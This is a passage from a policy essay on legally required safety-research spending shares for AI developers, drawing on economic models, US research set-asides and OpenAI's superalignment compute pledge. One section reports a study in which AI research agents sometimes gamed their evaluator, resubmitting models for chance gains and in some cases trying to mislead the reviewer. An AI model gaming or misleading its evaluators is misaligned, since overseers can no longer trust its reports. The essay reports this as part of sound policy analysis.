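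A government might also pay the extra $4.55 billion itself. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can make it safer when there are few firms, but riskier when there are many. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidizing only the more careful developers does not reliably promote safety if they are only slightly more careful than their competitors. A floor would at least prevent recipients from spending the whole subsidy on speed.

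These models are stylised, and *Information in risky technology races*, which describes a related model, cautions against relying too heavily on any of them, including its own.

### Safety findings that speed up capabilities

Some safety research also helps developers build stronger systems. For example, better methods for catching a model's false answers also make it easier to train the model to give correct ones. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good, and notes that supporting alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) can sometimes increase the danger.

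Safety research can also advance capabilities, and how much this matters for a floor depends on whether the developer moves money from capabilities research or adds new money. If a dollar of safety research produces a fraction *k* of the capabilities progress that a dollar of capabilities research does, the developer's effective spending on capabilities is *C* + *kS*, where *C* is its capabilities budget and *S* is its safety budget. If *k* is 0.2, which is a guess, effective spending before the floor is $9.76 billion. It falls 25% to $7.33 billion if the developer moves money, and rises 9% to $10.67 billion if it adds money.

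So the objection is weak against a floor that moves existing money from capabilities to safety, because the developer loses more capabilities progress than it gains as long as *k* is below 1. The objection is stronger when the money is new, though a supporter could reply that sixteen times as much safety spending justifies a 9% gain in capabilities. That reply depends on how much the extra spending improves safety. A funder could also favour projects with a low *k*, but it is hard to predict which safety measures will turn out to be independent of capability, as Ren and colleagues found with benchmarks.

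### Safer systems that tempt developers to take more risk

In economics, risk compensation means using a technology more dangerously because it has become safer. Sam Peltzman, for example, claimed in 1975 that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of the same behaviour among AI companies, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains. In the model, a company can at any given time have a more capable system only by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough lets the company either keep the same performance at lower risk or build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. Competition pushes it towards the second option, which in some cases cancels the whole safety gain. Total risk can even rise, but only under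 assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very restrictive.

The safety gain remains if companies have already pushed performance as far as they practically can, because they cannot easily turn extra safety into extra performance. Oddly, a small safety improvement may therefore help most when companies are reckless, since those companies are already at the limit. Careful companies have held some performance back and may use it once safety improves slightly.

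Risk compensation can occur without a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single laboratory that chooses how capable a system to deploy after seeing how much safety work others have done. Let *a* be the amount of safety work, *c* the system's capability and *v* the value of life without the system, where catastrophe has a value of zero. In the simplest version, the chance of survival is *P* = *e*^(−*c*/*a*), and the laboratory maximises *P* × (*c* + *v*). Its best choice is *c* = *a* − *v*, or zero if *a* is less than *v*. The table uses *v* = 1 and also shows the results if capability can't usefully exceed 3.

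| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival, no limit | Chance of survival, capability limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

*Notes on risk compensation* uses two cases to illustrate how a laboratory might respond to more safety work by taking more risk. In the first, nothing limits how strong its systems become, and more safety work makes catastrophe more likely because the laboratory keeps deploying stronger ones. In the second, there is a limit, and the danger rises at first and then falls. Aviation followed the second pattern. Early safety improvements led to more crashes because they made flight popular, and hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and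 by then there was little to gain from flying more recklessly. The two cases are not forecasts, and the paper takes no position on whether the effect is large or small for AI.

A required share weakens risk compensation in one way, because a developer that moves money to safety has less left for building stronger systems. But the requirement doesn't control how the developer uses those systems, so a company with better safeguards could still respond by letting its model handle customers' bank accounts.

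A required share also keeps a developer from cutting its own safety work because someone else is paying for more. Public grants are more likely to lead to such cuts. ARI replies that funding from the US National Institutes of Health increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. But those grants supported research that companies could turn into products, so they are an imperfect guide to safety work, which a company might be glad to leave to others.

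### Too few researchers and projects

The hypothetical developer would have to increase its safety spending elevenfold even if it only moved money within its existing research budget. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a research community can't grow as fast as a budget.

Here too it matters whether the money is new. A developer that moves $3 billion out of capabilities also frees engineers and chips, and many of those engineers could learn to do safety research, while a developer that adds money has to hire. Universities would have the hardest time. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which also owns nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Academics often depend on companies for compute, and this influences what they study. A public agency that had to spend a third of its money on safety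 might therefore need to buy chips before it could fund many experiments on large models.

AI systems may be able to do some of the work themselves. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the agents ten faults to fix in small open models:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief
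- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets past the model's refusals
- prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in its data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions. The evaluator calculated the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks:

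gap closed = (new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 85% would have closed three quarters of its gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these results, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

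According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%, but Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best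 of roughly 150 scored attempts. More surprisingly, agents that began with a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip that trained the model, while the human researchers received $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. At that price, the invented developer's extra $3 billion would pay for about three million such searches, far more than anyone could use. For faults like these, the main constraint would become good tests instead of people or compute, because the agents need a score to improve.

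Compute matters more for harder problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect some faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each experiment long and expensive. In a trial closer to real conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions on an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Such experiments need a frontier model and the chips to retrain it repeatedly, and could use a large budget.

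The study provides little evidence about research without a clear score, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. Its first title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader than the later one. The researchers did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks, and the benchmarks may not reflect how a model behaves in use. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but some had tried to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic sells the system that did the work, which is another reason for outsiders to repeat the experiment.

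A required share of spending would not reward a developer for making safety research cheaper. A developer that fixed a fault for $1,000 instead of $1 million would still have to spend the difference on other safety work.

### A share or an absolute sum when budgets double

Suppose the hypothetical developer's research budget doubles every year. One law would require it to spend a third of that budget on safety, while another would require it to spend $3.33 billion a year.

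| Year | Research budget | Safety under a one-third share | Share that $3.33 billion represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $3.3 billion | 33.3% |
| 1 | $20 billion | $6.7 billion | 16.7% |
| 2 | $40 billion | $13.3 billion | 8.3% |
| 3 | $80 billion | $26.7 billion | 4.2% |
| 4 | $160 billion | $53.3 billion | 2.1% |

By the fourth year, the absolute sum is a smaller share than the 3% the developer spent before any law. A percentage requirement avoids this, but it requires safety spending to grow from $0.3 billion to $26.7 billion in three years, which makes the shortage of projects much worse. Phasing in the share at 10%, 20% and then one third would lower the first steps to $2 billion and $8 billion, but the developer would still reach $26.7 billion in year 3.

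Fast growth also makes a floor less of a burden than it seems. If the developer meets the floor by moving money out of capabilities, its capabilities budget falls from $9.7 billion to $6.67 billion, but at this rate of growth it returns to $9.7 billion in about six and a half months. The floor delays each later level of capabilities spending by the same amount of time. People who want more time for safety research may think that delay too short, while a developer racing a foreign rival may think it far too long.

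### Requiring or rewarding a result

A fixed share regulates what a developer spends, whereas liability, safety cases and prizes depend on what it achieves.

With the legal liability that Bengio and colleagues favour, no regulator has to define safety research, and developers gain nothing by relabelling other work as safety. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that insurance, bonds and compensation funds assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible after an existential catastrophe. It supports liability only alongside licences and tests before deployment. A required minimum share has an advantage over liability here because it funds research before anything goes wrong.

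Safety cases also apply before harm occurs, since Bengio and colleagues would require developers to show that their plans keep risks within limits set by the government, as aircraft makers do. Developers would be liable if their claims later proved false. The burden grows with the danger, because it is easier to show that a weak system is safe. People can therefore support the rule without agreeing on how powerful AI will become, whereas it is hard to choose a percentage without such agreement. But the government needs reviewers who can recognise a bad argument, and Bengio and colleagues are unsure that it can build this expertise quickly. Current tests can show that a model is dangerous but can't reliably show that it isn't. If nobody has found a dependable way to detect deception by a model, its developer must either hold it back or persuade the reviewers to accept weak evidence. Research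 funded through a required share could supply the missing methods, so the two rules could work together.

American proposals from the autumn of 2026 mostly followed the results-based approach. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, described Senate talks on letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. Anthropic's draft bill would require testing and regular independent reviews. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or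 a loss of human control. Neither proposal, as reported, sets a minimum for safety spending. A developer that expects to pass the tests would probably prefer them to a spending minimum, which would cost it the same however safe its models were.

Governments can also pay for results, through the prizes and advance market commitments that Bengio and colleagues suggested. Companies can't win a prize by relabelling work, but contestants must fund their own attempts, which favours companies that already have chips over the universities that Hatheway describes. The sponsor must also decide in advance how to measure success. The automated research agents learned that resubmitting the same model sometimes earned a better score, and a prize for the highest score would give people the same incentive. A careful sponsor would keep the test questions secret and require the winner to pass a second test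 before awarding the prize.

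## How percentage set-asides worked in other fields of research

The US government has used fixed shares in research funding since the 1980s. Three of the four shares in the table took effect. The fourth, for nanotechnology, never became law, but it is the closest to what the AI scientists asked for, because its supporters wanted a tenth of the nanotechnology research budget to go to studying the technology's hazards.

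| Purpose | Share | Base | Force | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research by small companies | 2.5% in 1998, 2.9% in fiscal 2015 | Large agencies' spending on outside research | Statute | From 1982; authority expired in September 2025 |
| Ethics of genetics | About 3%, later at least 5% | Genome research budget | Statute | From 1990 |
| HIV/AIDS | 10% | Whole budget of the National Institutes of Health | Agreement with Congress | Early 1990s to 2015 |
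| Hazards of nanotechnology | At least 10% | Federal nanotechnology budget | Draft bill | 2008, never enacted |

### Ethics research in the Human Genome Project

James Watson, the first head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), decided on his own how much of the budget to reserve for studying the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. He promised 3–5% when answering a reporter's question at a press conference. He expected genetic tests to create problems for doctors and patients, and wanted substantial funding to discuss them. That is a good reason to have a programme, but it would justify 2% or 8% about as well as 5%. Jean McEwen, who later directed the programme, said it began "almost as an afterthought", according to the National Human Genome Research Institute, which now runs it (NHGRI, 2014).

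Funding legislation first set the share at 3%, and in June 1993 Congress required "not less than 5 percent". The provision, *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute*, lets the institute's director spend less in a year when too few proposals meet the legal standards for review, but the director must certify this to a committee in each house of Congress. An AI floor could include the same exception to allow for a shortage of good projects. The duty to tell Congress would discourage a director from using the exception as an excuse to spend less.

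Sources differ on which budget the 5% comes from. The statute reserves 5% of the money appropriated for the institute's genome work. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) describes 5% of the extramural budget, which funds researchers outside the institute, and gives a total of $23.53 million for fiscal year 2023. If an institute keeps a fifth of its money for its own laboratories and staff, 5% of the rest is 4% of its whole budget.

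The money pays for training and shared resources as well as research, and goes to scholars in many disciplines, including history. At first, most of it was probably spending that would not have happened without the rule, because the programme was new and geneticists had little reason to fund such work themselves. This can't be confirmed, because nobody can observe what the institute would have spent otherwise.

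People disagreed about the results. Hoke reported in *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates* that the programme's influence on decision-makers was growing as its first findings came in. Benowitz reported in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* that Paul Billings of Stanford thought it had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena". Both can be right, since a research programme can inform legislators without producing any rules. Billings was judging the programme by a result that the 5% set-aside did not require.

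Dolan, Lee and Cho ask whether science policy in the public interest can exist within a program funded by a set-aside from the genome institute's own budget. The scholars who study the consequences of genetics depend for funding on an institute whose main job is to advance genetics. A safety team inside an AI company is in a similar position, and its employer can also decide whether to publish its findings.

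### The share for small companies

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research programme in 1982 so that small, innovative companies would do more federally funded research. Each agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research must put a percentage of that money into the programme, and 11 agencies take part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). Because the programme is meant to support a type of company rather than a particular field, a project on battery chemistry and one on vaccines count equally if a qualifying company does the work.

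Checking whether a company is small is much easier than checking whether a project is about safety. Even so, agencies have struggled to show that they comply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Federal Research* recorded that in 1998, when the share was 2.5%, programme officials told auditors they were meeting the requirement, but some thought that agencies were interpreting "extramural budget" differently.

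By fiscal year 2015 the minimum was 2.9%. Eight of nine agencies with usable data met it, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. The auditors could not tell whether the Defense Department or the Environmental Protection Agency had met it, because neither reported how much money it had committed to outside research. Most participating agencies said they had trouble using those figures to calculate how much they had to set aside.

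Some of the trouble comes from timing. According to SSTI, a non-profit group that follows innovation policy, contracting delays can push an award into the next fiscal year, and some agencies may spend their money over two years or more. The Small Business Administration, which oversees the programme, counts what an agency commits in the current year, regardless of which year's budget the money comes from. Suppose an agency with $1 billion of outside research must commit 2.9%, or $29 million, a year. If $10 million of its awards slip into the next year, it will report 1.9% in one year and could report 3.9% in the next, even though it planned for 2.9% in both. An AI developer that rents chips under long contracts could have the same problem, and a rule that averaged several years would reduce it.

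An agency can also reduce the amount it must set aside by moving work into its own laboratories, because the percentage applies only to outside research spending. GAO examined the effect of applying it to total research budgets instead. A set-aside based on outside research would be almost meaningless for an AI company. The hypothetical developer with a $6 billion research budget gives universities $100 million, so a one-third share of its outside research would be about $33 million.

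GAO told a Senate committee that by 2014 agencies had used the set-aside to make more than 156,000 awards to small companies, worth nearly $40 billion in total. That is roughly $250,000 per award. These totals don't show how many of the companies would have won ordinary research contracts anyway, or how the research compared in quality with what the agencies would otherwise have funded.

### Ten per cent for AIDS

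In the early 1990s, NIH and Congress agreed to spend 10% of the agency's budget on AIDS research. The share was large because AIDS was an emergency. Most patients then survived for less than a year after diagnosis, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*. Because the share applied to the whole NIH budget, each extra $1 billion for NIH brought another $100 million for AIDS research, whether or not there was enough new work to justify it.

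By 2015 the share of NIH's budget reserved for AIDS research was worth about $3 billion a year. The *FY 2015 Trans-NIH Plan for HIV-Related Research* states that the Office of AIDS Research, part of NIH, had a legal duty to plan all of the agency's AIDS work and set priorities for it. But a reserved share can fill up with marginal projects even when an office oversees it. In 2014 a working group sent NIH's director, Francis Collins, a list of priorities for the next three to five years, according to COSSA's *HIV/AIDS Research Portfolio Review Working Groups Submits Science Priorities Report to NIH* (2014). In August 2015 NIH published new rules for money designated for AIDS. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *NIH Priorities for AIDS Research* lists vaccines, better ways of preventing infection, and treatments with fewer side effects among the high-priority topics. NIH lowered the priority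 of research with no direct connection to HIV infection.

In December 2015 NIH dropped its 10% set-aside for AIDS research and announced that it would redirect $65 million of AIDS grants that year, according to KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*. That is only about 2% of the AIDS budget, but it is a poor estimate of how much had gone to weak or loosely related projects, because the review covered grants up for renewal.

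NIH could end the 10% share for AIDS research without a new law because Congress had stopped instructing it to maintain the share. Collins told his advisers that no other disease received a set proportion of the budget and that the argument for keeping one for AIDS was "not a defensible one", according to a news report carried by KNUST, a university in Ghana. He added that ending the share had freed NIH to refocus its AIDS research. AIDS still mattered to NIH, but effective treatments had also made the 10% share hard to justify.

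Advocates then had to argue for a specific amount. In January 2016 nearly 140 organisations asked President Obama to include a promised $100 million increase for HIV research in NIH's budget (AVAC, *Letter to President Obama*, 2016). Under the old arrangement, HIV research would have received some of that increase automatically as NIH's budget grew. Making the case each year burdens researchers who need stable funding, but it also lets the funder ask what the money is for.

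### The campaign for a nanotechnology floor

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of billionths of a metre, where familiar materials can behave differently. Gold, for example, is normally inert but becomes highly reactive as nanoparticles. Particles this small can also pass in and out of living cells. By 2008 companies were selling more than 600 products containing nanomaterials, including socks with silver particles that leaked out in the wash, according to *Lawmakers fret over health, safety impacts of nanotechnology* (Physics Today, 2008). Silver is toxic to fish, and nobody knew how much the tiny particles added to the danger.

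In 2008, the federal government was spending about $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology through the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The initiative had been slow to plan its research on environmental, health and safety risks. It produced a list of topics without priorities in 2006 and a strategy without timetables or funding levels in February 2008. Bart Gordon, the Democratic chairman of the House science committee, responded with a draft bill that would have reserved at least 10% of the initiative's total budget for risk research.

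At a hearing that April, published as the House Committee on Science and Technology's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), Gordon argued that scientists did not yet know which nanomaterials were dangerous and lacked instruments to monitor them in air or water. Regulators needed that knowledge to write sound rules, and companies needed the rules to invest with confidence. He also warned of a public backlash like those against nuclear power and genetically modified food. His arguments were mostly about how safety research helps an industry, whereas the AI scientists relied much more on the danger of catastrophe.

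A rough spending plan supported Gordon's percentage. Andrew Maynard of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, asked for $50 million a year for targeted work on known problems and $100 million for exploratory research. The total of $150 million was 9.8% of the $1.527 billion planned for 2009. P. Lee Ferguson, a chemist at the University of South Carolina, told a Senate committee that at least 10% was needed to develop ways of detecting nanomaterials in the environment, testing their toxicity and assessing exposure. The AI scientists' request for a third has no comparable list of costs.

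### One floor for 13 agencies

The White House had proposed $76.4 million for hazard research in 2009, half of what a 10% floor would have required. The initiative coordinated 13 agencies but did not control their research budgets, and some agencies spent far more on hazards than others. The table uses the planned budgets that Physics Today published.

| Agency | Nanotechnology budget | Hazard research | Share |
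|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | $431.0 million | $1.8 million | 0.4% |
| National Science Foundation | $396.9 million | $30.6 million | 7.7% |
| Energy Department | $311.2 million | $3.0 million | 1.0% |
| National Institutes of Health | $225.7 million | $7.7 million | 3.4% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $110.4 million | $12.8 million | 11.6% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $14.9 million | $14.3 million | 96% |
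| Whole initiative | $1,527 million | $76.4 million | 5.0% |

(The total includes smaller programmes.)

The draft set a 10% floor for the initiative as a whole, which would have required another $76 million. Requiring each agency to reach 10% would have taken about $96 million, because the standards institute and the Environmental Protection Agency were already above the floor and their surplus would not have counted toward the other agencies' shares. A collective floor costs less, but somebody must decide whether the Defense Department or the Energy Department gives up the money. A rule for the whole AI industry would involve the same choice between a collective floor and separate ones. Under a collective floor, one developer with a large safety team could let the others fall short.

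Floyd Kvamme, a venture capitalist who co-chaired President Bush's council of science advisers, told the committee that the floor was "problematic in both practice and principle". In practice, the initiative could not direct the agencies' spending, and many projects were only partly about hazards. In principle, he thought that scientific priorities should determine the budget and that 10% was arbitrary. The council's review called fixed percentages "misguided" and warned that they might reduce research on both beneficial uses and risk.

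The second part of that warning reflected the council's wish to keep hazard research close to the development of new materials, so that scientists considered risks and benefits together. Although the floor would have doubled spending on risk, a chemist who would have tested a new coating for toxicity might leave the job to a separate hazard programme that never tests it. This could happen, but the council offered no example. Vernon Ehlers, a Republican on the committee, also worried that separate studies might not apply to a particular product, because each nanomaterial can behave differently.

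Kvamme's alternative depended on having good priorities. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) judged the agencies' process for setting them reasonable but unfinished. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), a later review by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the initiative's 2008 strategy lacked clear objectives and an estimate of the resources required. Without a costed plan, setting priorities was no better than fixing a percentage as a way to decide how much to spend.

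The industry's main trade group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, strongly supported the bill as drafted. Its members stood to gain from public research that cleared up doubts about their products, and the floor would not have applied to their own budgets. A one-third floor on an AI company's own research, by contrast, would restrict how the company spends its own money.

### Why the floor did not become law

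Gordon's committee approved its bill on 7 May 2008, three weeks after the hearing, without the 10% requirement. The White House had opposed the requirement, and the senior Republican on the committee, Ralph Hall, had said that hazard research should not be funded at the expense of the initiative's other work. According to the American Institute of Physics, Hall and Ehlers both co-sponsored the resulting bill. Dropping the requirement may have helped win their support, though neither the hearing nor the news coverage establishes that it did.

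The House then passed the bill, which no longer reserved a fixed share, by 407 votes to 6. The Senate did not act on its own version, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2011) notes, and ran out of time that session. Gordon's committee introduced an almost identical bill in January 2009, according to *Nanotech safety high on Congress' priority list* (2009), but Congress did not enact that one either. Bills from 2014 and 2015 contained plans and oversight for hazard research, but the Congressional Research Service lists no minimum percentage among their provisions.

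The public database in Gordon's draft survived longer than the floor. The U.S. Congress' *National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), as the committee reported it, would have created a database of hazard projects, with each project's funding history and research objective. Kvamme had also objected to the cost of databases. But a database lets outsiders recount the spending under their own definitions, and people already disagreed about how to count it.

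### How much the agencies were already spending

The National Nanotechnology Initiative reported $37.7 million of hazard research in fiscal year 2006. It defined this as research whose "primary purpose" was to understand and address the risks of nanotechnology. GAO's auditors reviewed all 119 hazard projects at five agencies that together accounted for 96% of the reported money. They read abstracts and grant applications, discussed doubtful cases with officials, and concluded that 22 projects, worth about $7 million, did not meet the definition.

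Many of these projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect dangerous chemicals. They concerned the environment and safety, but the hazards they addressed didn't come from nanotechnology. The auditors blamed the reporting system, which gave agencies no guidance on dividing the cost of mixed projects and had no suitable category for projects like these, so officials put them under the closest available heading. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting a model that detects bank fraud as safety research.

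The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies made its own count and found $13 million of research that was "highly relevant" to hazards and another $16 million that was "substantially relevant".

| What counts as hazard research in 2006 | Amount | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the initiative reported | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
| The same, without the projects GAO rejected | about $31 million | 2.4% |
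| Highly or substantially relevant projects | $29 million | 2.2% |
| Highly relevant projects only | $13 million | 1.0% |

A 10% floor would have required $130 million, three and a half times the first figure and ten times the last. These counts are closer together than the 3% and 30% for the hypothetical AI developer, probably because nothing in nanotechnology was as large and as hard to classify as training from human feedback.

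The official total could also be too low. GAO found relevant work that the initiative left out, either because the agency responsible did not mainly fund research or because the project had another primary purpose. For instance, NIH scientists who develop a way of delivering drugs with nanoparticles may also learn a lot about what the particles do in the body. A narrow definition would have penalised the combined research that Kvamme wanted to encourage.

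For fiscal year 2010 the agencies reported about $90 million of hazard research, roughly 5% of the total. For 18% of the projects it reviewed, GAO could not confirm that hazards were the main focus, and it again criticised the lack of detailed guidance. Spending had more than doubled without a floor, and it kept rising, as Kvamme had predicted, to $109.9 million in 2012. A supporter of the floor could reply that 5% was only half of what Gordon had proposed, and that congressional pressure may have caused some of the increase. The growing number of products on the market may also have contributed, and the figures cannot separate the two effects.

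### What carries over to AI

The genome case gives the best reason to think that a percentage protects a small programme. Three decades after Congress wrote the 5% into law, ELSI researchers still receive it, although most of the institute's scientists would presumably have other uses for the money. However, there is no comparison with a similar ethics programme without a reserved share. Nanotechnology is also a partial counterexample, because reported spending on hazards kept rising until at least 2012, even though total federal funding declined after peaking at $1.9 billion in 2010.

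Only the AIDS share clearly outlived its original reason, and one case is a weak basis for a general rule. It does suggest that legal form matters, because Congress and NIH could let an informal agreement lapse, whereas repealing the genome share would take an act of Congress. The small-business programme has an expiry date, which forces legislators to reconsider it but can also interrupt work they want to continue. Its authority expired on 30 September 2025 and had not been renewed when the Congressional Research Service updated its account that December. A review date that leaves the share in force until legislators change it would avoid the interruption.

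The nanotechnology audits provide the most detailed evidence on classification. About a fifth of the reported money was in the wrong category, even though there was no required minimum and officials had much less to gain from a generous label. The audits therefore can't show how much relabelling a minimum would cause. In the Chinese tax programme, where companies saved money by relabelling, researchers estimated the relabelled share at 24%. The two figures measure different things, but an AI regulator should probably expect errors of at least this size even if nobody tries to cheat.

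None of these shares exceeded 10%, so they offer little guidance on what happens when a funder must suddenly redirect a third of its budget. The three that took effect applied only to public money, as the nanotechnology floor would have, even though industry analysts thought that private investment in the field had been outpacing government investment since about 2006. Because the funding was public, GAO could investigate disputes by obtaining grant applications and questioning the officials who had classified them. An auditor who wanted to recalculate an AI company's safety spending would first need the legal power to see its experiments.

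## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute, and what other developers disclose

OpenAI is the only frontier developer known to have publicly promised a share of its resources to safety research. It did so on 5 July 2023, more than three months before the scientists asked for a third. No outsider could inspect its records, so most of what the public knows about the outcome comes from former employees and people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

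In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. OpenAI wanted to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to expand its work. It also planned to train misaligned models deliberately to see whether its tests would catch them. A new Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the research, although the company expected many other teams to contribute.

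The team's work was to add to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of models like ChatGPT, so the pledge, as stated, was for additional spending. Leike said publicly that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### Twenty per cent of what?

The words "to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but the announcement didn't explain how the company would spread that compute over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

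Suppose that a developer had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and that its computing power then grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown at that rate since 2019, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The table gives compute in chip-years, where one chip-year is the work one 2023 chip does in a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute over four years |
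|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the growing total | 20,000 | 50,000 | 125,000 | 312,500 | 507,500 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 3.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.8% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 | 0.8% |

Many people probably took the pledge to mean the top row, which is 25 times as large as either of the bottom two. The pledge's text rules out that reading but is consistent with any of the others.

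Because OpenAI fixed the base in July 2023, it had in effect promised an absolute amount, and it has since grown so much that even the 20,000 chips a year in the second row would look small. The New Yorker valued the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Over four years, $1 billion is $250 million a year. In a later letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren put the company's spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. A fifth of that would be $35 billion a year.

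### Ten months of refused requests

OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and between reviews researchers could request extra compute, known internally as "flex". About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that its regular budget never came near 20% of the July 2023 stock, and that senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and the company did not respond to Fortune's questions.

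The team did publish some research. In December 2023 it described experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said that the shortage worsened after this, partly because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get chips for it. If the five are right, the team's compute suffered from a power struggle that had little to do with the pledge, whereas a binding share would not have depended on one executive's standing. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start, which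 would mean that OpenAI never budgeted for the pledge.

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said that it had merged these researchers into its wider research arm. This can help, because researchers who sit beside the people training a model can see its faults sooner. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted more testing of models under development and a "very tight feedback loop". President Bush's science advisers had made a similar case for keeping research on nanotechnology's hazards close to the development of new materials. But merging the team makes a promise of resources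 for safety harder to check, because an auditor can no longer look at a separate budget and has to decide which of the researchers' experiments count as safety work.

By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The departures don't show how much compute the remaining researchers had, but they make it harder to see who would have used a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023.

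### OpenAI's reply to the senators

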